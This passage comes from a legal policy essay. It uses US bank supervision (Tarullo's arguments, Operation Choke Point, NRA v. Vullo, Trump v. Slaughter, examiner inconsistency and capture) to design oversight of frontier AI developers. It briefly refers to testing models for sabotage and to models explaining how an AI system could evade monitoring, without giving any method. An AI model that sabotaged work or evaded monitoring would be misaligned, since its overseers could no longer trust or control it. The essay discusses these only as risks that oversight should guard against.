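Critics of bank supervision think agencies have escaped the rules that apply to everyone else. Zaring (2023) argues that banking regulation does not meet the standards of administrative law. Parajon Skinner (2024), in *Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, complains that Federal Reserve supervisors have full discretion to decide what is safe and sound, and are not legally required to present evidence for their decisions. She cites subjects such as climate change and crypto assets, where an official's view of what is unsafe might reflect politics as well as finance. Representatives of large banks told the Senate in 2019 that the word "supervision" did not appear in the relevant laws.

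Tarullo shows that this last claim is wrong. Congress has used "supervise", "examine" and "regulate" as separate terms, sometimes in the same statute. It has required the agencies to review their supervision after a costly bank failure, and to let banks appeal important supervisory decisions. In 1963 the Supreme Court observed that bankers tended to follow regulators' recommendations without formal proceedings, and praised how well the system worked. Tarullo concludes that courts should read the APA alongside these banking laws, and that most supervision is lawful on that reading.

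To test this view, Tarullo imagines a bank that pays a consulting firm to maintain its credit models. Examiners find that nobody has updated the models for recent defaults. They issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) that cites the 2011 guidance on model risk, and later lower the bank's management rating. The bank could argue that examiners punished it for departing from detailed guidance. The Federal Reserve could answer that its examiners had studied this bank's models and found a real danger. Tarullo thinks the Federal Reserve should win but says it would be rash to predict the result.

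Tarullo then imagines a harder case, in which the agencies allow banks to use AI models to make small loans with little human involvement, but issue guidance saying that banks should compare the models' predictions with actual results at least once a month. Examiners automatically issue an MRA to any bank that does this less often. Tarullo accepts that a court would be more likely to treat this guidance as a disguised rule, because examiners no longer judge each bank individually.

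But he doubts a rule would be better, because regulators would know too little about AI lending to write a precise one. They could write a vague rule, which examiners would still have to interpret bank by bank, or a blunt one, such as a ban on some models or a much higher capital requirement. Either could be worse for society than a continuing discussion between examiners and banks.

Tarullo defends supervision itself persuasively, since Congress has plainly approved the practice. His defense of particular pieces of guidance is less persuasive, because a statute that assumes examiners will supervise gives a court no rule for how rigidly they may apply a number in guidance. He concedes to critics that agencies face surprisingly few legal requirements when they assign ratings, given how much ratings matter, and he would give banks a better review within the agency.

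In his 2026 article, Tarullo writes that courts have not significantly impeded supervision so far. He thinks hostile rulings are unlikely in the near future, partly because the agencies have given banks "essentially everything they have asked for". The agencies' lack of court defeats is therefore weak evidence that their old practices were lawful. Their new leaders wanted lighter supervision anyway, so the concessions are equally weak evidence that those practices were unlawful.

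Tarullo's best argument rests on more than a century of banking laws, and he advises caution about extending it to other fields. An AI authority therefore could not rely on it and would need its own statute that recognized supervision and gave examiners discretion.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

The Federal Reserve did not say which legal changes it had in mind in December 2024, but one was almost certainly *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court had decided that June. The decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may give weight to the agency's opinion, especially if the agency has held it consistently.

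Suppose a statute forbids developers to "deploy" an unsafe model, and the authority makes a rule that "deploy" includes use by only the developer's own staff. Before 2024, a court might have upheld the rule because its reading of the statute was reasonable. A court would now ask whether it was the best reading, and the developer might win. An examiner who asked the developer to delay using a model internally for two months would then have less legal support for the request.

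The decision did not change when an agency must ask for comments, what counts as a policy statement or when an agency's action is final. Congress can still give an agency discretion, in which case a court checks that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly, but does not choose for it. The bank agencies can argue that they have this discretion, because section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act allows an order when a practice is unsafe "in the opinion of" the agency.

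Courts were never very likely to give guidance *Chevron* deference, so *Loper Bright* affects informal supervision mainly by making the formal powers behind it less certain. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty for AI by stating that the law covers internal use and that the authority may decide which risks are unreasonable.

### Testing the AI expectation

The hypothetical one-page expectation on independent checks is that a developer will have someone who did not build a model look for mistakes in the model's safety tests. Whether it would survive a legal challenge depends on who issues it.

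#### A federal agency with a safety statute

Suppose Congress forbids developers to create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and gives an agency the power to inspect them and issue orders. The page would probably count as a statement of policy. It states that it is not a rule, but under *Appalachian Power* that disclaimer would not be enough. The page also lets a developer use any method at least as likely to find a serious mistake as the one it describes, which helps more. In *General Electric*, by contrast, EPA had offered only two methods.

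The sentence about unfinished checks is the riskiest because it sets a deadline: a developer should tell the authority within seven days what safeguards it is using. The deadline leaves examiners little room for judgment and looks much like a reporting duty. The agency could drop the deadline or put it in a short, separate rule with public comment.

The agency could also lose the case through its examiners' behavior. Suppose they visit six developers and find that four have no independent checker. If the examiners issue findings to all four without further discussion, they are treating the page as a rule, as in Tarullo's example of the monthly comparison. If two of the four show that their own methods have caught serious mistakes, and the examiners drop the matter, the agency has good evidence that its examiners use discretion. It should record such decisions and publish the reasons without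 naming the developers, so that others know which alternatives are acceptable.

A finding should rest on facts about the developer. For example, "Your engineers ran this test six times and reported two results" is much easier to defend than "You did not follow our guidance."

The agency should also send the page to Congress and the GAO, since the GAO would probably treat it as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The page expires after a year, and the agency would have to send it again each time it was reissued. The agency could also ask for comments for a month, even if the APA did not require it. This would take little effort for a single page and might reveal a mistake.

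#### A federal agency without one

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with developers, could publish the same page now, but only as technical advice. A developer that sued over the page would probably lose, because ignoring it would have no legal consequences.

The legal position changes if another agency attaches a consequence to the guidance. If the Defense Department refused to buy models from developers that did not follow CAISI's guidance, a developer would have reason to challenge that decision, and the department would have to find authority for it in the laws on government purchasing. CAISI's staff should avoid hinting at penalties they cannot impose. A threat over what a developer says or publishes could also violate the First Amendment.

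CAISI's guidance is therefore the least vulnerable to legal challenge and the easiest to ignore. *Loper Bright* makes almost no difference to CAISI, which has no regulatory statute for a court to interpret.

#### New York's AI office

New York's State Administrative Procedure Act governs how the state's AI office, DIGIT, applies state law, rather than the APA, the Congressional Review Act or *Loper Bright*. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule in the State Register and allow at least 60 days for comments. The act exempts interpretive statements and statements of general policy that have no legal effect in themselves and are merely explanatory.

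To decide whether a policy is a rule, New York's courts ask whether the agency applies a fixed, general principle without considering the circumstances of each case. In *Schwartfigure v. Hartnett* (1994), the state's labor department recovered mistakenly paid unemployment benefits by withholding half of each new payment from everyone who owed money, whatever their situation. The state's highest court held that this was a rule, so the department should have followed the rulemaking procedure.

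DIGIT could therefore publish the page as advice, as long as it considered each developer's reasons for doing something else. It would be legally risky for DIGIT to announce that any safety framework without an independent check was too vague to comply with the RAISE Act, and that it would refer every developer with such a framework to the attorney general. That would be a fixed principle backed by a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer could challenge it in state court, usually within four months of a final decision.

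The seven-day notice would be easier for DIGIT to justify than the checker, because the RAISE Act expressly lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements. DIGIT could make the notice a binding rule after a 60-day comment period and leave the rest of the page as advice. DIGIT would then learn quickly when a developer had begun using a model before anyone finished checking its safety tests, and could ask why.

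## Preventing political misuse and hidden changes of policy

Officials can follow every required procedure and still use a private request for a purpose the legislature never authorized, such as driving out a lawful business they dislike. Agency leaders can also relax oversight by quietly telling examiners to stop asking about a subject while the published guidance stays the same. Banking has had disputes of both kinds, and people on each side often treat allegations as facts.

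### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that helped fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. Goolik (2015), in *FDIC tightens the noose around Operation Choke Point*, describes it as an attempt to "choke out" companies that officials considered high-risk by denying them access to banks. Some of those companies were legal, including payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at high interest rates.

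According to an opinion article in American Banker, the FDIC had published a list of more than 30 types of "high-risk" business, most of them legal, about two years before the operation. The Justice Department used the list in the slides that introduced its plan. The FDIC withdrew the list in mid-2014 to correct what it called a misperception that the agency prohibited or discouraged such customers.

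Some FDIC officials had wanted banks to get roughly that impression. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014), they debated how to make sure bankers saw the list and would "get the message". The committee concluded from internal emails that senior officials opposed payday lending on personal grounds and tried to use supervision to stop it.

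Thirty-five members of Congress asked for an independent investigation, which led to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point and Supervisory Approach to Institutions* (2015). According to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Role ‘Inconsequential’ to Operation Choke Point* (2015), the inspector general called the FDIC's role in the Justice Department's operation "inconsequential" but found that some officials had departed from the agency's written policy on higher-risk customers.

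The best evidence of misuse concerned refund anticipation loans, which were not on the list and let taxpayers borrow against an expected tax refund. The FDIC began pressing banks to stop offering these loans around 2008, after comments by its chairman, Sheila Bair, and the last three banks offering them had stopped by 2012. American Banker reports that the 2015 audit found the pressure was within the FDIC's authority, but that the way officials applied it needed further investigation. In a later review, the inspector general called this use of supervisory powers "aggressive and unprecedented", according to ABA Banking Journal.

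The loans were expensive, and there may have been good reasons to ban them. But the FDIC ended a lawful product without making those reasons public. Nobody has proved that it did the same to every business on its list. Payday lenders sued but settled in 2019, so no court decided how far the pressure had gone.

### The letters about crypto

Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC sent about two dozen banks letters asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activities while it reviewed the risks. These activities included letting customers buy bitcoin through the bank's app. The FDIC released redacted versions of the letters after the crypto exchange Coinbase backed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act.

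The letters prove that the FDIC asked banks to stop, but not the broader allegation that regulators secretly planned to cut the whole crypto industry off from banking, which critics call "Operation Choke Point 2.0". Most of the letters concerned services the banks wanted to offer, rather than accounts for crypto companies. The FDIC also had reason to worry, since several large crypto firms collapsed in 2022.

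The more serious problem was that the pauses had no clear end. In October 2023 the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had set no timetable for reviewing banks' answers and had not explained what would complete a review. A bank could answer every question and still wait indefinitely, which would have much the same effect as a ban even though the FDIC had not banned the activity.

An AI authority could easily repeat this mistake with the two-month delay in using a new model to build its successor. An examiner might ask for two months, find the new sabotage tests inconclusive too, and ask for two more. The request should state an end date and the evidence that would justify lifting it sooner, and only a senior official should be able to extend it.

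### Reputation as a reason to object

Bank examiners could criticize a bank for "reputation risk", the danger that it would lose customers or money because of bad publicity. A bank can fail because its depositors lose confidence, but an examiner who relied on reputation risk could object to almost any unpopular customer without showing how the bank would lose money. If the examiner expected depositors to leave, a finding about liquidity would address the problem more directly.

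The OCC and the Federal Reserve announced in the first half of 2025 that their examiners would stop considering reputation risk. That August, President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking", which gave the bank regulators 180 days to remove reputation risk from their guidance and manuals. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to make the change binding. The rule would also bar examiners from pressing a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or because the customer is in a lawful business that officials disfavor.

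The order also told regulators to look for banks that had themselves refused customers for political or religious reasons, a practice known as "debanking", and to consider penalties. In September 2025 the OCC announced that it would consider a bank's record on debanking when it reviewed applications, including those for mergers. If a bank had stopped lending to coal companies because it expected them to lose money, it might now have to persuade an examiner that its motives were financial while it waited for permission to buy another bank.

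That may be a reasonable way to protect customers, but it gives officials new leverage over whom banks serve. Trump's order took one vague ground away from examiners and asked them to judge banks' political motives instead, which is not much easier to do impartially.

### *NRA v. Vullo*

The Supreme Court considered when such pressure violates freedom of speech in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo had been superintendent of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which now houses the state's AI office, DIGIT.

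In 2017 DFS began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, endorsed for its members. One policy, Carry Guard, covered some costs from the unlawful use of a gun, which New York law bars insurers from covering. Vullo's lawyers point out in *Brief in Opposition* (Katyal, Havemann and Alekseyeva, 2025) that three companies involved in NRA-endorsed insurance later admitted violations and paid penalties.

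In February 2018, during the investigation, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Two months later, Vullo sent guidance letters to the insurers and financial institutions that DFS supervised. She encouraged them to evaluate and manage their risks from dealing with the NRA and similar groups, "including reputational risks". The same day, in a press release with Governor Andrew Cuomo, she urged banks and insurers to end their arrangements with the NRA, according to the NRA's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (DeJulius, Schaffer and colleagues, 2025).

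The NRA also alleged that Vullo met privately with executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, before she sent the letters. It said she told them that DFS would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo denies that the meeting took place. The case had not reached trial, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true.

#### Persuasion and coercion

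The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a First Amendment violation. Vullo could criticize the NRA forcefully and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but she could not use the state's power to punish or suppress its speech. The Court asked whether a company could reasonably have understood her conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress that speech, and an offer of leniency could be as coercive as a threat.

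The justices based this on a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers lists of books it considered objectionable. The commission reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to check how they had responded. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that the Court called this informal censorship, although officials may give a business genuine advice on how to comply with the law.

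Lower courts had used four questions to distinguish persuasion from coercion, and the Supreme Court accepted them as helpful but not exhaustive:

- What words and tone did the official use?
- Did the official have regulatory authority over the company?
- Did the company perceive a threat?
- Did the official mention adverse consequences?

Vullo's power to investigate and fine the insurers mattered a great deal. The alleged meeting also made the letters look more threatening, so the Court did not settle whether the letters would have been coercive by themselves. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) finds the Court's reliance on the meeting a little confusing, since the other insurers would not have known about a private meeting with Lloyd's.

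In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The courts never determined whether she had met with Lloyd's or made the offer.

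The decision left financial regulators "wide latitude", according to Bloomberg Law's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court’s Narrow NRA Ruling* (2024). They can still warn companies about risks and enforce the law against a company that happens to work with a political group. But a supervisor's informal power makes an innocent remark easier to mistake for a threat, a concern that would not arise in the same way if a blogger urged insurers to drop the NRA.

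### Relaxing oversight where nobody can see

Banks know when an examiner demands too much and can complain to the agency's leaders or to a sympathetic member of Congress, but the public usually cannot tell when an examiner demands too little. Tarullo argues that this difference allows an agency's leaders to carry out "stealth deregulation" through supervision. They would normally have to propose a change and answer comments to weaken a published rule, but they can weaken the oversight behind it by telling examiners to concentrate on something else or by demanding more evidence before approving an enforcement action.

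Suppose a rule lets a bank calculate its own capital requirement with a model, and examiners check that the model works. If the examiners are told to spend less time on these checks, the rule stays the same, but banks can more easily use models that understate their risk. Even when an agency announces a new policy, outsiders may not know what it means in practice. Tarullo notes that when regulators decided in 2025 to focus on financial risks rather than "process", the public could not tell whether checking these models counted as process.

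The results of lax supervision may take years to appear. People living near a polluted river may notice quickly that inspectors have become lax, but a faulty bank model may look fine until a recession. Examiners also adjust to what they think their leaders want, even without an instruction. If the leaders overrule an examiner and the bank finds out, the bank may ignore the examiner's next request too, so a careful examiner may avoid raising subjects the leaders seem to dislike.

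Staffing cuts and approval requirements can have a similar effect. Tarullo cites a report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. In April 2026 its leaders also began requiring specific approval for any horizontal review. He agrees that some limits on these reviews are justified, since examiners had sometimes used them to impose particular procedures, but he considers the approval requirement more far-reaching.

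Leaders can have good reasons to relax oversight, and an election may have given them a mandate to do it. Secrecy can hide a relaxation as well as the increases in strictness that banks have long complained about. A hidden relaxation is harder to correct because nobody affected by it knows to object.

### Presidential control of the agencies

American regulators' independence from the president used to provide some protection against both kinds of misuse. Congress put many agencies under boards whose members the president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this arrangement was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

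President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three powers the Court treated as executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them on the government's behalf.

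Dozens of other agencies have similar boards. The decision directly affects the FDIC and the regulator of credit unions, according to *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump to remove* (Gargano, 2026). It makes less difference to the OCC, because the president could already dismiss its head as long as he gave the Senate his reasons.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The Court held that governors keep their protection against removal because central banking has a distinct history of independence, and that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*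 (2026) explains that the Court left her in office for now, but did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify removing her.

The exception rests on the history of monetary policy, which is a different job from supervising banks. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that it remains unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection. When Trump ordered closer White House oversight of independent agencies in February 2025, he exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

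#### Why this matters more for supervision than for rules

A new agency head usually needs months to replace a rule but can, within days, change what examiners ask for. America's Credit Unions' *A New Era of Presidential Authority* says the ruling could make examination priorities for the group's members shift faster when administrations change. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) similarly advises companies to plan for less continuity.

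One argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Another is that the FDIC's officials were formally independent when they pressed banks over tax refund loans. But voters can hold a president responsible only for changes they can see. Tarullo thinks direct presidential control will probably make good supervision even less likely, since politicians want banks to lend more in normal times. He also concedes that the weak supervision before the 2023 bank failures lasted several years under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties, so independence was clearly not enough.

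If Congress created a federal AI authority, it would face a hard choice between giving the authority power and protecting its independence. If the authority could issue orders, make rules or sue developers, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. Congress could try to protect a body that only investigated and reported, because the Court suggested that an agency with no executive power might still be independent. Even that protection is uncertain, since according to DLA Piper, the dissenting justices included the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies at risk, although it mainly investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

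Congress could also require several board members, or members of both parties, to approve important decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. If an AI authority needed four votes out of five to restrict a dangerous model, two members could block the restriction. It would be better to require four votes to withdraw a published expectation. Even so, leaders who wanted weaker oversight could leave the expectation in place and not send anyone to check whether developers were meeting it.

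*Slaughter* does not apply to New York's government, but DIGIT belongs to a department whose head the governor appoints. A future governor who wanted to attract AI companies could have DIGIT ask fewer questions without amending the state's AI law.

### Requests about what a model says

An AI examiner might ask a developer to change the answers that millions of people get from its model, whereas a bank examiner's requests rarely concern anyone's opinions. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might have violated the state's consumer protection law.

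Under the four questions that courts use, the letters look worrying. Bailey could sue the companies under that law, he mentioned the possibility, and his complaint was about an answer to a political question. A company could reasonably conclude that it would have less trouble if its chatbot gave more favorable answers about the president. The letters were at least public, so people could criticize them. An examiner could have made the same suggestion in a routine meeting without anyone outside knowing.

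Courts have not yet settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the company's chatbot as protected speech. An authority should not rely on that ruling. Developers and users have their own speech rights, and pressuring a developer because it publicly criticized the government would be a problem even if its model's answers were not protected.

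Three hypothetical requests from a DIGIT official show where the line might fall:

- The official asks a developer to stop its model from giving detailed help with making a biological weapon. This concerns speech in a broad sense, but also a catastrophic risk that state law tells developers to address. The official can explain the danger without mentioning anyone's opinions.
- The official asks the developer to make its model less critical of the governor's AI policy, and adds that the office could be relaxed about a late incident report. This is close to what the NRA alleged against Vullo, and the offer makes it worse.
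- The official asks the developer to stop its model from explaining how an AI system could evade monitoring. The request may be sensible if the answers would help someone disable a safeguard, but it could also suppress published research that embarrasses developers or the office.

For the third request, the official should ask the developer to limit the specific capability that causes concern, rather than the whole subject. The official can check for political bias by considering whether they would make the same request if the model's answers favored the other side of a political argument.

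Secretly relaxing an expectation would be easier. Suppose a new director of an AI authority privately tells examiners to stop asking whether anyone independently checked a model's sabotage tests. The expectation would remain on the authority's website, and developers would have no reason to complain. If nothing went wrong for two years, the director could cite that as evidence that the checks had been unnecessary.

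### Safeguards against both kinds of misuse

Publishing expectations helps because a developer that receives an odd request can compare it with the published text and ask which risk it addresses. Officials should have to tie every request to a purpose in the statute, and "public trust" should not qualify, because examiners could invoke it as freely as reputation risk. But no one can tell from the published text whether examiners still apply it.

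A log of contacts between officials and developers would help prevent political misuse and hidden changes of policy. For every meeting, call or letter in which an official asked for a change, the log would record who took part, what the official wanted, the legal purpose, and any other case the official mentioned. If DFS had kept a reliable log in 2018, it might have settled whether Vullo met with Lloyd's and what she offered. Such a record would benefit honest officials as much as companies. Because a dishonest official could omit a call, the developer should keep its own log and an auditor should compare the two.

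The authority may relax its expectations without contacting developers, so the log should also include leaders' instructions to drop a subject, decisions not to pursue a finding, and deadline extensions. The authority could publish yearly totals without naming companies. Suppose it issued 40 findings in one year and 12 in the next. If its examiners worked 8,000 hours in both years, developers may have improved or examiners may have become more lenient. If the hours fell to 2,500 in the second year, findings per hour barely changed, and the drop in findings came mostly from less examination.

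Appeals help only when a firm thinks an examiner has asked for too much. A developer will not appeal against leniency, and it may not object to a corrupt bargain either. In the NRA's account, Lloyd's was offered something valuable, and the NRA, which suffered as a result, was not present. Outsiders who believe an official has pressed a developer to act against them therefore need a way to complain. According to Goolik, the FDIC set up a phone line and an email address in 2015 for confidential complaints from banks. An AI authority should also accept complaints from developers' employees, customers and outside evaluators.

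Outsiders cannot complain about something they never learn of, which is a reason to publish findings eventually. Removing developers' names would not hide much, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a finding concerned. It would work better to delay publication. The authority could publish each finding and its outcome after 18 months, leaving out details that would help attackers or reveal valuable techniques. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, so the finding would be less commercially sensitive than an old finding about a bank's loans. Developers might still be less frank if they expected embarrassment or lawsuits, so the authority should tell them in advance what it will publish.

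Inspectors general can read confidential files much sooner than the public can. They exposed the FDIC's open-ended pauses on banks' crypto activities and its pressure on banks over tax refund loans, though the banks had already given up the loans by then. Inspectors general often review weak bank supervision after a bank fails, when the law requires a review. An AI statute could instead require a yearly review of a sample of cases, including some that examiners had closed without action.

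Inspectors general also need protection from the leaders they investigate. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. *Slaughter* did not decide how far the president can directly remove officials below the head of an agency. Congress could give the annual review to the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. In New York, the state comptroller, whom voters elect separately from the governor, could conduct the annual review of DIGIT.

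## Keeping examiners consistent and independent

Two honest examiners under no outside pressure can reach different conclusions about the same firm. At a bank, the difference can decide whether a merger goes through. The discretion that lets examiners disagree also leaves room for capture, in which an authority or its staff come to serve the firms they oversee instead of the public. Economists have measured the disagreement quite well, but they have had much more trouble finding out how common capture is and what causes it.

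### The same bank under two examiners

American banks can choose their regulator by choosing their charter, and a risky bank may pick the agency it expects to be more tolerant, so a simple comparison of strict and lenient agencies would be misleading. But at many state-chartered banks, state and federal examiners take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months. Congress encouraged this in 1994 to spare banks from facing both in the same year. Because the turns follow the calendar, neither side should systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

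*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation between state and federal examiners to compare their ratings from 1996 to 2010. Both used the CAMELS scale, on which 1 is the best grade. When a federal examiner took over from a state one, a bank's overall grade worsened by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's grades over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners later reversed some of these changes and made 55% of all upgrades.

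Most examinations did not change the grade. After a first federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks, and at the next state examination, upgrades exceeded downgrades by about 5 per 100. The gap was widest in the management grade, where examiners have the most discretion.

Banks behaved differently depending on which examiner was in charge. Under federal examiners, they reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. Some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal visit, so the ratings may understate the true difference between examiners.

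The gap between state and federal ratings doesn't show which examiners were right, since the federal ones could have been too harsh. But the gap was larger in states where more banks failed. At an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of serious trouble later, which would raise a 2% risk to 2.8%. Agarwal and colleagues concede that these are correlations and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero. In their 2014 study, they wrote only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

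The state regulators' association, CSBS (2018), disputes the study's premise that ratings stay fixed between examinations. It points out that supervisors can change a rating whenever they learn something relevant, and often did during the financial crisis. Some changes that the study attributes to a new examiner may therefore reflect new information about the bank. That would make the results less precise, but it is hard to see why it would make federal examiners look tougher year after year.

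The study also covers mostly small banks in good condition, because only banks with a grade of 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. It provides little evidence about how examiners differ at the largest banks, which are the closest equivalent to a frontier AI developer.

### Private knowledge and personal strictness

Some disagreement between examiners is useful because their job is to find information that the public cannot see. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much information examiners add by building a model to predict the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies from public data. Six financial ratios explained about 68% of the variation in ratings, and expanding the list to 34 variables, including market prices, raised the share explained to only 71%.

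The remaining 30% or so is a mixture of private information and the examiner's own judgment, which the model can't cleanly separate. Both seem to matter. Ratings departed from the prediction about 12% less when examiners worked off-site and 15% less when the bank was more than 50 miles from their office, as one would expect if examiners learn something by being at the bank.

But some examiners were also consistently tougher than others. An examiner who had graded one point more harshly than the model in the past still graded about a quarter of a point more harshly, after allowing for differences between banks and years. The results held when Beyhaghi and colleagues compared the same bank under different examiners, which suggests they were not just due to tough examiners being sent to weak banks.

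Examiners' strictness also varied with the economy. They were lenient before crises and strict afterward, which is nearly the opposite of what a bank's community would want. Leniency in a boom lets banks take on risks, and strictness in a slump discourages lending when businesses most need it. A rating one point tougher than predicted was followed by assets about 6% smaller the next year and a little more capital, while unexpectedly lenient ratings were followed by slightly more bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of federal examiners on loan growth, so it remains uncertain how much strictness reduces lending.

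An authority therefore has to reduce the variation that comes from examiners' temperament while keeping the variation that comes from their knowledge. A formula that reproduced the model's predictions would be perfectly consistent, but it would leave no reason to send examiners to the bank.

### Comparing, checking and appealing

Bank agencies try to keep examiners consistent and independent in several ways, including horizontal reviews, in which one team examines the same practice at several banks. If four banks use models to predict credit card losses, separate teams may disagree about how much testing is enough. A single team can apply one standard, and it may notice that one bank predicts losses half as large as the others do for similar customers.

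These reviews take specialists away from other work and require banks to answer another set of questions. They can also let the bank with the most elaborate procedure set the standard for everyone. In their April 2026 *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Federal Reserve staff to judge banks against supervisory expectations instead of the best practice in the group, and to show each bank confidentially how it compared. Those corrections are sensible, but the same memo introduced the requirement for specific approval of horizontal reviews. That requirement is harder to defend, because comparing banks is one of the few ways to discover that two teams have been applying different standards. In September, the Federal Reserve issued a further *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) to cover matters the earlier statements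 had left out.

A second approach is to have someone outside the examination team read a draft rating or finding before the bank receives it. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up an elaborate version of this for the eight largest banking groups. A committee of senior supervisors, economists and market specialists oversees all eight, and members of the individual teams serve together on five committees below it. Tarullo thinks this makes oversight more consistent and lets examiners raise tentative concerns with colleagues, sometimes before mentioning them to the bank.

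The program is also expensive, and Tarullo sees no realistic prospect of extending it to thousands of smaller banks. Participants told him it had begun to grow rigid even before the recent cuts. Adding readers also adds delay, which did a good deal of harm at Silicon Valley Bank. Guynn and Williams say the criticisms in the written report should not differ materially from those the bank heard at the final exit meeting. If examiners follow this, the second reader has to review the criticisms before that meeting, when changing them is less embarrassing and harder for the bank to lobby for.

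Appeals take little work for the agency because it reviews only disputed cases, and a reasoned decision can guide other examiners. But they correct only grades that are too harsh. Suppose ten banks all deserve a 2, but strict examiners give five of them a 3 and lenient examiners give the other five a 1. The average is right even though every grade is wrong. If all five banks with a 3 appeal and win, the average falls to 1.5, and the grades are more consistent but too generous on average.

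The agency can correct this by reviewing a random sample of favorable grades at the same time. Guynn and Williams instead encourage banks to report any failure by supervisors to follow the new operating principles, which gives banks another way to complain but doesn't help the people whom leniency would harm.

Leaders can also make every examiner more lenient at once. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Some of these banks may have improved, but the Federal Reserve also changed its definition of "well managed" after the 2024 figure, so the increase doesn't show how much the banks themselves changed.

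### Jobs, status and old mistakes

In the familiar theory of capture, an examiner goes easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, because the bank can pay far more than the government does. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), by the law professor James Kwak, argues that capture can also happen without any reward, when regulators come to share an industry's view of the world because they identify with its people, respect their status or move in the same social circles. An examiner captured in this way sincerely believes that the bank is safe.

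The economist Edward Kane offered a subtler account of self-interest after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Many savings and loan associations, which specialized in mortgage lending, had become insolvent, but supervisors often let them stay open. Because the government insured their deposits, they could keep attracting money. Their owners had a strong incentive to gamble with it, since they might recover if the gamble succeeded, while the insurance fund and eventually taxpayers would bear the loss if it failed.

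Kane argued that closing an association would have exposed its supervisors' earlier mistakes, so officials who hoped for better-paid work after leaving government preferred to postpone closures until they had left. They were protecting their own records rather than doing a favor for a future employer, but the public would have paid for the delay in either case.

Tarullo thinks this explains only part of what happened. Congress was also pressing supervisors not to close the associations, and some supervisors may not have understood how bad the losses were. Kane did not clearly distinguish agency leaders, who knew when their terms would end, from ordinary examiners, many of whom never planned to leave and could not have overruled their leaders. Since 1991, Congress has also required reviews of costly bank failures, which now gives officials who care about their reputation a reason to act early.

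Evidence on job moves also counts against the simplest version of the theory. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced bank regulators' careers through their published résumés. They found that more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency, more should have left when enforcement was weak. The researchers prefer a "schooling" explanation, in which banks hire former regulators because they understand demanding rules, and regulators gain by becoming experts in them.

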